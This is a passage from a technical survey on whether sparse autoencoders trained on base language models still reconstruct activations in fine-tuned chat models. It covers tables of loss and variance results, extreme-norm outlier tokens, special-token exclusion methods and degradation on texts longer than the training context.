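| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15 | WildChat | 0.090 | not tested | not reported | about 50 |
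| *DLM-Scope* | Dream-7B Instruct | 1 to 23 | masked text, rollouts | about equal to native | not given as a number | about equal | several levels |
| *DLM-Scope* | Dream-7B Instruct | 27 | rollouts | far above native | not given as a number | not reported | several levels |

The useful comparison is between the two loss columns within a row. Ranking the models by loss added isn't meaningful, because the rows differ in text, layer and sparsity, and the Dream-7B loss is a different quantity. Outside the last layers, the base SAE comes close to the native one except on Qwen, where it does much better than the native SAE on the Pile and about a fifth worse on rollouts.

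Two SAE collections from 2026 would allow a test at every layer of a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B. *Qwen-Scope* has SAEs for all 28 layers of the base version, with an L0 of 50 or 100. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* has them for every layer of the instruction-tuned version, with a target L0 of 80 or 160. The collections differ in SAE design and training text, so a fair test would splice SAEs from each collection into both models to separate those differences from the effect of fine-tuning.

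## Fine-tuned models on which the base autoencoder fails

Base SAEs came close to native ones at most layers of the chat models described so far. They failed badly, even on ordinary text, in the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, which Google released in February 2024. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), which reports these tests, calls the model "unusually cursed".

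The two Gemma SAEs have 32,768 latents each and read the residual stream as it enters layer 9. The table gives their results on the Pile.

| Target model | SAE | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss added | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma v1 2B chat | native | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% | 302 |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | transferred | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% | 40,534 |
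| Gemma v1 2B (base) | native | 39 | 2.11 | 2.56 | 0.45 | 95.63% | 77.6% | 80 |
| Gemma v1 2B (base) | transferred | 6,928 | 2.11 | 98.30 | 96.19 | −832% | −266,213% | 855,916 |

In the chat model, the base SAE adds 6.99 nats of loss and the native SAE adds 0.06. The base SAE lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 0.044 to 0.00004, and its squared error is 134 times that of the native SAE.

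Transfer in the other direction is even worse. The chat SAE activates 6,928 latents per token in the base model, about a fifth of its dictionary, compared with 60 in the chat model. The spliced loss is 98.30 nats, while a uniform guess would give 12.45, so on most tokens the spliced model puts nearly all its probability on wrong answers.

Special tokens can't explain these results, because the test left out outlier activations, which in both Gemma models all came from the token that marks the beginning of a text. Later work sometimes overlooks the failure. For example, *Group-SAE* (2024) cites the 2024 tests as showing that SAEs transfer between the base and chat versions of the first Gemma.

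The 2024 post attributes the failure to unusually large differences between the weights of the two models, which Tom Lieberum of Google DeepMind had noticed. A later measurement supports this. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) divided the size of each weight matrix's change during fine-tuning by the matrix's original size, then averaged the results for each model. The average was 0.610 for the first Gemma 2B, 0.140 for Mistral 7B v0.1 and 0.049 for Gemma 2 2B. Farrell and colleagues found that a base SAE added almost the same loss in the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B.

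### How a shift in the activations breaks the SAE

Dividing each native SAE's squared error in the table by the share of variance it leaves unexplained gives the variance of the activations. This is about 360 in the base model and 1,450 in the chat model, or about four times as large. The same ratio is 1.1 for Mistral and 1.2 for Qwen1.5. These figures are approximate because the explained-variance score may average per-token ratios.

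Larger activations in the chat model would push more of the base SAE's latents over their cutoffs. But if scale were the only problem, we would expect fewer of the chat SAE's latents to fire in the base model, because its inputs would be smaller than usual. The number rose more than a hundredfold, so the mean or the directions of the activations must also have changed.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows that a change of direction is enough to break an SAE. It trained five copies of the same small transformer from different random seeds and ran one copy's SAE on the activations of the others. Variance explained was negative at every point inside the network, and the SAE reconstructed random noise with a matching mean and covariance much better than it reconstructed those activations. Applying a single rotation to the activations before the SAE brought variance explained to within 0.025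 of its value in the source model.

Independently trained models need not use the same directions, but a chat model starts from its base model's weights, so a complete rotation is less likely in Gemma. We could test this by fitting a rotation between the two models' activations on one set of texts, then running the base SAE on rotated chat activations from different texts. Subtracting the difference in means first would show how much of the failure comes from a constant offset.

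A simplified calculation shows how an SAE can work under a moderate shift but collapse under a larger one. It assumes a ReLU SAE with 32,768 latents in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2B. Each latent has the same direction in the encoder and decoder, the directions are random unit vectors, and on a particular token every inactive latent scores 1 below its cutoff.

Fine-tuning now adds a vector of length d to the activation. This changes each latent's score by the vector's component along that latent's direction. The changes are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of d/√2048. A latent switches on if its score rises by more than 1, and the decoder then adds the excess to the output along that latent's direction.

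| Length of the shift | Latents switched on | Length of their output in the direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 22.6 | 750 | 8 |
| 56.6 | 6,900 | 192 |

The outputs add up because every latent that switches on points partly in the direction of the shift. With a shift of 22.6, the extra latents reconstruct about a third of it, which reduces the error. With a shift of 56.6, they produce 3.4 times the actual shift, and the squared error is more than seven times what it would be if none had fired. The shift in the last row is long enough to switch on about as many latents as the chat SAE activated in the base Gemma. Real latents don't have random directions or equal margins, so only the general pattern should carry over.

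The later layers then receive a vector unlike those they received in training. They normalize its length before using it, so if the overshoot is large, they mostly receive the direction of the error. If that direction is similar on every token, most of the information about the text is lost.

A TopK SAE can't activate thousands of latents, so it can't fail in exactly this way. It can still activate the wrong k latents or give them the wrong strengths.

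### Fine-tunes for mathematics and Python

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024), Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea tested two task-specific fine-tunes. One was MetaMath-Mistral, a version of Mistral 7B trained on mathematics problems, and the other was a version of the first Gemma 2B trained on Python code. They used public base SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of Mistral and layer 6 of Gemma, and ran each SAE in the base model and the fine-tune on the same 256,000 tokens. They excluded outliers when measuring loss and variance explained.

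| Target model | L0 | Clean loss | Loss added | Variance explained | Latents that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 83 | 1.78 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.76% |
| MetaMath-Mistral | 90 | 1.94 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64% |
| Gemma v1 2B (base) | 54 | 2.65 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 48.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B Python | 85 | 3.29 | 4.21 | −10.27 | 0.1% |

The Mistral SAE added almost the same loss after the mathematics training as before it, although the share of variance it left unexplained rose from 32% to 42%. In the Python model, the Gemma SAE added eight times as much loss as in the base model, and its squared error was about 11 times the variance. This SAE and its layer were different from those in the 2024 tests, so the failure in those tests was probably not due to a badly trained SAE.

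The developer of the Python model started from Gemma's chat version, where base SAEs already fail, so the Gemma result doesn't show that training on Python code breaks SAEs. Running the same SAE in the chat model would have separated the effects of the chat and Python training.

The MetaMath result is better evidence about task training, but Kutsyk and colleagues had no native SAE, so they could not tell how much of the remaining error a better SAE could remove. They also tested every model on text from the SAE's training dataset. MetaMath-Mistral probably differs most from its base model on mathematics problems, so these tests may understate the SAE's error on it.

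L0 rose by only 31 in the Python model, so the number of active latents would have been a poor warning. Nearly half of the SAE's latents never fired in the base model. Almost all of these fired in the fine-tune, but the highest activation in a sample of 100 of them was just 1.1. Most of the error therefore probably came from latents that already fired in the base model and had the wrong activation strengths in the fine-tune.

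Some latents may carry over to the fine-tuned model even when the reconstruction fails. Kutsyk and colleagues recorded the activations of about 1,000 ordinary latents on the same tokens in the base model and the fine-tune. The correlation averaged 0.958 for the Mistral pair and 0.39 for the Gemma pair, but about 10% of the Gemma latents had a correlation above 0.8. Kutsyk and colleagues warn that these high correlations could be noise. A high correlation would show that a latent still fires on the same tokens, but not that the fine-tuned model still uses the latent's decoder direction in the same way.

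### Predicting failure from the weights

Predicting whether an SAE will transfer before running it would be useful, especially for someone choosing among thousands of fine-tunes. Based on the 2024 explanation, comparing the models' weights might allow this. Here are Wang's measurements next to the transfer results for the same models.

| Base and chat pair | Relative weight change | Result with the base SAE |
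|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.011 | FVU barely changes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.015 | FVU barely changes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | loss added does not rise, except at the last layer |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 | loss added is 3% higher than in the base model |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.140 | loss added is 0.10 nats, against 0.08 for a native SAE |
| Gemma v1 2B | 0.610 | fails |

The Mistral row assumes that the 2024 tests used v0.1. The change for v0.3 is only 0.006, so Gemma v1 ranks the same either way.

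The order fits the explanation, which may also help explain why Galichin and colleagues found that fine-tuning had such a small effect in Qwen2.5. Those models' weights changed very little, which could account for the small effect without any assumption about conversations in the pretraining data.

The table has only one failure and no pairs with a relative weight change between 0.140 and 0.610, so it can't show where transfer starts to fail. The coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 would help fill this gap. Their developers continued pretraining the base models on specialized text, and Wang measured relative changes of at least 0.30. If weight distance predicts transfer well, base SAEs should do much worse on these models than on Qwen's ordinary chat models.

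A single number for how much the weights changed may not be enough to predict whether the base SAE will fail. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) ran the original SAEs on Gemma models after setting some of their weights to zero. With half the weights removed from Gemma 3 1B, FVU rose from 0.011 to 0.077 under magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, but only to 0.024 under Wanda, which also considers how large each weight's inputs are. Magnitude pruning did more damage to the reconstruction even though it changes the weights less overall. It also lowered L0 from 11.4 to 4.5, so a mismatch doesn't always make more latents fire.

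An average over the whole model also can't show which layers an SAE will fail at. In *DLM-Scope*, for example, the base SAE failed only at the deepest layer tested. Wang found that Gemma 2 2B's weights changed most in the middle layers and less near the end, but the residual stream carries the effects of earlier changes into later layers.

### Predicting failure from the activations

Kutsyk and colleagues ran each base model and its fine-tune on the same tokens and computed the cosine similarity between the two activations at each token. The average was 0.9648 for the Mistral pair and 0.6691 for the Gemma pair, consistent with the autoencoder transferring better on Mistral. They call the link between similarity and transfer anecdotal because it rests on two pairs.

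If every token had the average cosine similarity, the part of the fine-tuned model's activation perpendicular to the base activation would make up 7% of its squared length for Mistral (1 − 0.9648²) and 55% for Gemma. The Mistral SAE already left 32% of the variance unexplained in the base model, so a 7% change could be fairly harmless.

Cosine similarity can also be high just because the two models have the same mean activation. If that mean accounts for 90% of the squared length of the activations, the cosine will be about 0.9 even when the rest of the two activations is unrelated. It helps to recompute the similarity after subtracting each model's mean, and to report the distance between the means separately.

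Galichin and colleagues argue that similar activations can't fully explain why SAEs transfer. They ran their six base and chat pairs on 10 million tokens of pretraining text and kept the tokens where the cosine similarity was below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers (medians across models). They then calculated two ratios:

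- The SAE's squared error on the chat activation, divided by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE's output was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was.
- The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents in each model, this means that the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

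They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and doesn't need to create new ones. If so, a chat model's activation can be far from the base model's on the same token and still be a combination of directions the base SAE has learned.

The first ratio is a lenient test, because the base activation is a poor approximation of the fine-tuned one on tokens selected for having dissimilar activations. If the two activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, their squared distance is 0.8 times the squared length. A ratio of 0.5 would then leave a squared error of 0.4 times the squared length, which few people would call a good reconstruction.

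Low overlap between the active latents could also mean that the SAE is activating the wrong ones. Galichin and colleagues reject this explanation because the SAEs had a good FVU overall, but the two models are probably similar on more than 80% of the tokens in that average. Measuring FVU and added loss on only the dissimilar tokens, with a native SAE for comparison, would test their claim directly. They also rescaled each model's activations before comparing them, which removes one of the differences that can break an SAE.

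Their results are still compatible with the Gemma failure. In the models they studied, most tokens had similar activations before and after fine-tuning. In the Gemma pair, the average similarity was only 0.67, so the whole distribution had probably shifted.

The cosine test saves little work for a single fine-tune because it requires running both models, whereas measuring the FVU of the base SAE requires running only the fine-tune and the SAE. Comparing weights requires no text or forward passes, so it could be a useful first filter for many fine-tunes, followed by a splice test on those that pass.

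## Special tokens and activations of extreme size

The 2024 tests left out activations with far larger norms than the rest. These outliers occur on less than 0.25% of tokens in every model tested, but base SAEs reconstruct them very badly in chat models. Including them worsens the transfer results, and for Qwen1.5 it reverses the ranking of the base and native SAEs.

### Where the large values come from

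An outlier activation has a large norm because a few of its entries are extremely large. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B on short texts. Of about 40,000 numbers in a middle layer, at most four were extreme. The largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The extreme values appeared only in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token of the text and the first period or newline.

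The tokens with extreme activations vary by model. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token. Mistral-7B also has them at punctuation, newlines and some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

In Llama and Qwen models, these values have a life cycle that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced layer by layer:

1. One or two early feed-forward layers add the extreme values to the residual stream.
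2. The middle layers add very little to those entries, so the residual stream carries the values along almost unchanged.
3. One or a few layers near the end add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancels them.

The early layer in effect squares its input. If a token's vector lines up with one particular direction, the layer's output becomes extremely large. Otherwise, it stays an ordinary size. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry of the layer's input, at a position fixed for each model, controls whether this happens.

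The extreme values hardly depend on the text, but the later layers don't work properly without them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's loss on ordinary text became infinite, and its average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same values to their averages over other texts changed almost nothing, so the model uses them as constants.

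This suggests why the extreme activations occur at the first token and at punctuation. The first token is the only one that all other tokens can read from, so it is a reliable place to store a constant. Punctuation has little meaning to overwrite. Both explanations fit the locations, but they are conjectures.

### How one bad reconstruction spreads

These constants affect later tokens through attention. For each token, an attention head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the tokens up to that point, then adds up one vector from each token in those proportions. In LLaMA2-7B, from layer 3 onward, most of the weight goes to the two tokens with extreme values. These tokens contribute nearly the same vector at every position.

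Suppose a spliced-in SAE reconstructs the first token's activation badly. The next layer normalizes the reconstruction, then computes from it a key, which determines how much weight other tokens give the first token, and a value, which is the vector they receive.

- If the key is wrong, weight that should go to the first token goes to other tokens, and the head mixes in information it would normally ignore.
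- If the value is wrong, every later token receives the wrong constant.

Either way, the error enters the residual stream at every later position, and the following layers repeat the process with inputs that are already wrong. A bad reconstruction of an ordinary word also spreads, but that word usually gets much less attention weight.

Normalization removes the vector's length, so a reconstruction that points in the right direction but is much too long does little harm to attention.

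### Which tokens were outliers in the 2024 tests

For the 2024 tests, researchers scaled each model's activations to an average norm of √n, where n is the number of entries in the vector. They then set a norm threshold for each model family, searched 100,000 tokens of the Pile, and listed every token whose activation exceeded the threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Share of tokens | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
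| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 50 | 0.05% | all beginning-of-text tokens |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | 50 | 0.17% | 29% beginning-of-text, 71% others within the first 10 positions |
| Gemma v1 2B | 300 | 0.19% | all beginning-of-text tokens |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | 300 | 0.19% | all beginning-of-text tokens |
| Mistral-7B | 200 | 0.19% | 63% beginning-of-text, 26% first newlines, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 200 | 0.22% | 53% beginning-of-text, 46% newlines |

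The thresholds vary in strictness, from about 1.7 times the average norm for Qwen to 3.1 times for Mistral and 6.6 times for Gemma.

Multiplying out the shares gives about 49 beginning-of-text outliers in both Qwen models, but the chat model also has about 120 others, while the base model has none. In Mistral, the number of beginning-of-text outliers is also nearly the same in both models (118 and 116), while the number of other outliers rises from about 69 to 100. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have turned some ordinary tokens into outliers. This is plausible if a single entry controls the extreme values, since a small change to it could be enough. An SAE trained on the base model could not have learned these new outliers.

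The overall share of outliers also depends on the length of the test texts, because nearly every text has at least one outlier at its start. One outlier per text is 0.05% of tokens if the texts are 2,048 tokens long and 0.8% if they are 128 tokens long. Outliers can therefore make up under 1% of tokens and still appear in nearly every text.

### What filtering hides

The same researchers also ran the Pile tests on the two chat models with the outliers included. The table shows each result first without outliers, then with them.

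| Target model | SAE | L0 | Loss added | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | native | 101 / 101 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 99.01% / 99.01% | 69.2% / 69.4% | 1,054 / 1,054 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | transferred | 126 / 170 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 98.85% / 98.38% | 60.9% / 32.2% | 1,327 / 724,350 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | native | 27 / 28 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 95.75% / 95.73% | 76.1% / 76.2% | 198 / 198 |
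| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | transferred | 18 / 46 | 0.24 / 0.70 | 97.64% / 93.08% | 59.2% / −160.2% | 344 / 67,934 |

Outliers barely affect the native SAEs, which must have learned to reconstruct them during training, so the extra damage comes from the transfer.

For Qwen, the base SAE adds 63% more loss than the native one with outliers included, but 44% less after filtering them out.

For Mistral, removing the filter lowers loss recovered by only half a percentage point, but the gap between the base and native SAEs grows roughly fourfold, from about 0.014 to 0.055 nats. The base SAE is still usable, though the claim that it is nearly as good as the native one depends on the filter.

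The Qwen result also shows that nearly all of the extra loss from the outliers must fall on the tokens that come after them. The outliers raise the average added loss by 0.46 nats. If that came only from the model's predictions at the outlier tokens, which are 0.17% of the text, each of them would have to add about 270 nats, but a uniform guess has a loss of only 12 nats.

If the share of outliers was the same as in the census, the rise in L0 suggests that the base SAE activates about 20,000 of its 131,000 latents on each outlier in Mistral and about 17,000 of its 32,768 in Qwen. These SAEs use a ReLU, which does not limit how many latents can be active.

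The SAE breaks at these tokens and not elsewhere because the same relative shift moves a longer activation further. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by 5% of its length, an ordinary activation of length 64 moves by about 3, but an outlier of length 1,600 moves by 80. In the simplified calculation for the Gemma failure, a shift of 11 switched on one extra latent and a shift of 57 switched on thousands.

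It is less clear why Mistral tolerates such large errors. The SAE may make the vector too long without changing its direction much, in which case normalization would remove most of the error. Measuring the cosine similarity between each outlier and its reconstruction would test this.

#### Outliers can also improve the score

Outliers lower the variance explained when the SAE reconstructs them badly, but can raise it when they are reconstructed well. Delisle and Tan found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along a single direction, which they attribute to the extreme values. Their SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

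In a transfer test, this could hide a large gap between the transferred SAE and the native one. If the transferred SAE left 50% of the remaining variance unexplained and the native SAE left 33%, their total scores would be about 99.94% and 99.96%. This supports the earlier suggestion that a few large directions kept the FVU low in Galichin and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5, if their scores included the outliers without rescaling each activation.

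Removing only the first token is not always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B it cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

### Three ways to exclude a token

Papers often state that they "exclude special tokens", which can mean three different things.

- **Skipping the splice.** The token keeps its real activation, and the SAE replaces all the others. The result describes an SAE that researchers use everywhere except at these tokens.
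- **Masking the score.** The reconstruction still goes into the model, but the token does not count toward the average. This hides the token's own error and leaves the damage to later tokens in place.
- **Dropping the token from SAE training.** This changes the SAE and not the test. Splicing such an SAE in at the dropped tokens gives it inputs it has never seen, even in its source model.

| Study | SAE training | Test |
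|---|---|---|
| 2024 tests | outliers kept | skips the splice above a norm threshold |
| Kutsyk and colleagues | used public SAEs | removes activations above a norm threshold, for loss and variance explained only |
| Lieberum and colleagues | drops beginning, end and padding tokens | masks the scores of the same tokens |
| He and colleagues | drops beginning and end tokens | states no exclusion |

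The entries for the 2024 tests are inferences. The native SAEs' error did not change, so the outliers must have been in their training data. Masking the score could not have lowered Qwen's loss added from 0.70 to 0.24, for the same reason that the extra loss must fall on later tokens. The outliers must therefore have kept their real activations.

Kutsyk and colleagues may have either skipped or masked outliers. They set thresholds of 290 for Gemma and 200 for Mistral, which removed 0.24% and 0.7% of activations. They note that this made the sample slightly smaller, which fits either method. They did not apply the filter when they measured L0 or how often latents fire, so those figures include the outliers.

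Lieberum and colleagues describe only masking scores, and He and colleagues describe no exclusion in their tests. Both groups could still have skipped the splice at the first token. He and colleagues' losses of 0.09 to 0.16 nats at layer 15 suggest that they did, because Llama-3.1-8B's outliers occur mainly at that token and their SAEs were never trained on it. Anyone splicing in these SAEs should keep the real activation at the first token.

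The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) similarly masks beginning, end and padding tokens in all of its evaluations because some SAEs were not trained on them. The Qwen Team removed activations with extreme norms when training Qwen-Scope, whatever the token, but did not publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and each removed about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers they tested, so the exact cutoff seems to matter little in those layers.

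A poor score on outliers does not by itself show that the transfer failed. The SAEs in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reconstructed outliers badly in Qwen3-8B, where fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error at layers 6 to 15. Without a native SAE that was also trained with these tokens dropped, we can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of dropping them.

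Keeping outliers in training also has a drawback. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard SAE with one that scores latents by direction and ignores norm. The standard SAE had about 56,000 latents with no counterpart in the other, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. These latents mostly detected that an activation had a large norm, which is of little use for interpretation.

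### Template tokens

The 2024 census contains no template tokens (the markers around each message in a chat) because the Pile texts had no chat formatting. Lieberum and colleagues found that in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the markers before the user's message have much larger norms than other tokens.

A transformer's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If there is no system prompt, the opening markers of a first message therefore have the same activations in every conversation, and skipping the splice there loses no information about the request. The markers between the user's message and the reply come after the request, so their activations can carry information about it that influences whether the model refuses.

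When Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat SAEs, they dropped the user prefix but kept the markers before the reply. They trained their base SAEs on unformatted text, so a comparison at these markers will probably favor the native SAE. That gap is a real loss in performance from transfer.

A norm threshold can hide this drop in performance, since it may remove some template tokens in one model but not in another. The 2024 tests on instruction data used the same thresholds as the Pile tests, and the published results do not list which tokens the thresholds removed from the instruction data.

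### How to report outliers

The following steps add little to the cost of a splice test:

1. Check the numerical precision. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how extreme values in Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit float16 format, and became infinite. The bfloat16 format has a much wider range, and Lieberum and colleagues found that using it made almost no difference to their splice results.
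2. Record the norm of every activation in the target model and list the tokens above a stated multiple of the median, with their positions and their share of the text. Do the same for the source model to find outliers that fine-tuning created.
3. Splice each SAE in at every token, then again with the listed tokens skipped. Report L0, loss added and variance explained for both runs.
4. Report the reconstruction error separately for ordinary tokens, outliers, the markers before the user's message and the markers before the reply.

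If both SAEs get much worse when the outliers are included, probably neither learned to reconstruct them. If only the transferred SAE gets worse, as in the 2024 tests, fine-tuning changed these activations too much for it to reconstruct them. An experiment on the first token or the markers before the reply would then need a native SAE or a base SAE trained further on the chat model.

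## Texts longer than the training context

Outlier activations mostly occur near the start of a text. Positions far from the start cause a different problem, which can affect an SAE even in its source model.

To collect training data for an SAE, researchers cut documents into pieces of a fixed length, called the training context. They run the language model on each piece and store the activation at every position. If the pieces are 128 tokens long, no activation in the training data depends on more than 128 tokens of text. The SAE will still run on an activation from position 5,000, because its encoder takes one vector at a time and doesn't take the position as input, but it may reconstruct that activation poorly.

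### How long the training texts are

Gao and colleagues used a context of 64 tokens for all their experiments, including those on GPT-4. A popular set of open SAEs for GPT-2 small, released in 2024, used 128, and He and colleagues used 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B. Two papers from 2026 used shorter contexts than He and colleagues did. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik trained on sequences of 256 tokens in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, and *ScopeSAE* used 512 for Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters.

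Chat and reasoning transcripts can be far longer than the training context. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) sorted a small reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems into short (under 1,000 tokens) and long (over 8,000). In an 8,000-token answer, 87% of the tokens lie beyond a training context of 1,024 tokens, and 99% lie beyond a context of 64.

### The break in GPT-2 small

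The clearest failure comes from a 2024 test of the GPT-2 small SAEs trained on 128-token texts. The researchers ran the model on 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the dataset used to train the SAEs, in texts of 1,024 tokens, the longest input GPT-2 accepts. At each position they recorded L0, the squared error and the loss added by splicing in the SAE for one layer.

All three measures followed smooth trends up to position 128 and rose sharply after it. The SAEs for layers 1 to 4 degraded most, while those for the late layers did not degrade much until about position 200. The researchers almost missed this difference because they first looked only at positions that were powers of two, and the SAEs for every layer looked bad at position 256.

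The SAEs that degraded most on longer texts had some of the best scores at the training length. In the release's figures, the layer 1 SAE explained 98% of the variance and added about 0.03 nats of loss, while the layer 10 SAE explained 91% and added about 0.2 nats.

Two question-answering benchmarks show the same reversal. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a short passage, and GPT-2 small answered 26.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. Splicing in an early-layer SAE barely lowered this accuracy, while a late-layer SAE lowered it appreciably. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and a blank to fill in, so its prompts run past the training context. The model's accuracy there was 41.9%, which fell to about zero with an early-layer SAE and to about two-thirds of that with a late-layer SAE. Choosing a layer by its LAMBADA accuracy would therefore have selected one that fails on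 the longer prompts.

### Why late positions might be different

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. An SAE with a 128-token context was trained with only 128 of these vectors. A reader of the 2024 results suggested that this could explain the failure, and proposed testing it by adding the position vector by hand when splicing in the reconstruction. If the SAE's only problem is position vectors that were absent from its training, the loss added should drop.

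One of the researchers agreed that this explains most of the error at layer 0, where the activation is just the sum of the token and position vectors. He doubted that it explains the error at later layers, because activations there are about ten times longer and the original position vector is a small part of them. This argument is not conclusive, because the early layers can compute new position-dependent signals, which need not be as small as the original vector.

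Another guess in the same discussion was that the encoder fails to suppress noise. On unfamiliar activations, many of its roughly 24,000 latents could cross their cutoffs by accident, as in the calculation for the Gemma failure. This would raise both L0 and the error, as happened here. Unusually large activation norms were not the cause, since norms were slightly smaller at late positions than at early ones.

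The two explanations are compatible, because unfamiliar position signals could push the latents over their cutoffs. But they have different implications for other models. Pythia, Llama and Gemma use rotary position embeddings, which rotate vectors inside the attention calculation and add nothing to the residual stream. If added position vectors are the main problem, SAEs for these models should work better on long texts. Participants in forum discussions of the GPT-2 result reported that Pythia SAEs did.

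### A slower decline in newer models

The Llama Scope SAEs are a better guide to current models. He et al. tested them on the first 8,192 tokens of 166 longer documents from L-Eval, a benchmark for long texts. Over the last 1,024 of those tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 was 55, compared with 50. For comparison, the base SAE in Mistral-7B-Instruct had 26% more squared error than the native one.

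The 12% has several weaknesses as an estimate of the effect of length:

- It compares the ends of L-Eval documents with ordinary training text, so it mixes position with the type of text. The first 1,024 tokens of the same documents would be a cleaner baseline.
- The SAE used 10% more latents and still had more error, so the gap at equal L0 must be larger.
- He and colleagues report that the decline levels off at around 8,192 tokens, but that is also where their documents end. Llama-3.1 accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens.
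- They measured squared error and L0 but not loss added, so the effect on predictions is unknown.

Reconstruction error also rises with position inside the training context. Google DeepMind measured it over sequences of 1,024 tokens for Gemma Scope SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero on the first tokens and rose quickly over the next few. For SAEs on attention outputs it was nearly flat after 100 tokens, and for SAEs on feed-forward outputs it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly. In the residual stream it kept rising and leveled off more gradually. The added loss was too noisy to show a clear trend, although it seemed slightly lower on the first few tokens.

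This gradual rise suggests that activations at later positions are harder to describe. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations at one position vary across texts. It grew steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal without this dependence on position. SAE training, however, applies the same sparsity target at every position. A TopK SAE therefore activates too few latents on late tokens, while a JumpReLU SAE can activate more, as the Llama Scope SAEs did.

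Luo and colleagues found a possible source of the extra content. After a latent fires, the activations at later tokens stay partly aligned with its direction. Adding a contribution from latents that had fired a few tokens earlier reduced the reconstruction error on later tokens, but only when those latents came from the same document. So some of what an ordinary SAE misses is information the model carries over from earlier text, such as the topic.

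Lubana and colleagues also prove that if an SAE's sparsity budget, the number of latents active at once, is no larger than the number of directions in which activations vary locally, some activations that are very close together must activate different sets of latents. The SAE can still reconstruct these activations accurately, so reconstruction error may not reveal the problem. A researcher following one latent through a long transcript could see it switch off although the model's state had hardly changed.

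The failure in GPT-2 and the decline in Llama therefore look like different problems. GPT-2 starts failing exactly at the training length, which suggests that something is missing from the training data and that longer training texts could fix it. Llama's decline is gradual and begins within the training context, so longer training texts would not fully fix it.

### When the length of the test text changes the score

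Delisle and Tan scored one released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths. The variance explained fell as the texts got longer, even though the SAE did not get worse.

| Length of text | Share of variance in the dominant direction | Variance explained | Variance explained outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 97.6% | 80.6% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 88.1% | 82.2% |

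Longer texts have proportionally fewer of the outlier activations that create the dominant direction. The SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, so the total FVU is close to the FVU outside the direction multiplied by the share of variance outside it. This gives 0.194 × 0.124 = 0.024 at 128 tokens and 0.178 × 0.670 = 0.119 at 2,049 tokens. The total FVU rises fivefold because its denominator, the total variance, shrinks.

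Variance explained depends on how many outliers a text contains, so a drop on long transcripts is not enough to show that the SAE fails because of length. Short test texts can also raise an SAE's score even if it is no better at reconstructing them. The squared error at each position avoids this problem because it does not depend on how many outliers the rest of the text contains.

L0 can also shift. Delisle and Tan ran six Llama Scope SAEs on 128-token texts from Wikipedia and measured an L0 between 29 and 35, whereas He et al. had set the thresholds for an average of 50 on their own training data. The type of text may explain part of the difference, but a lower L0 on short texts is consistent with activations becoming denser at later positions.

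### No test of a changed model on longer text

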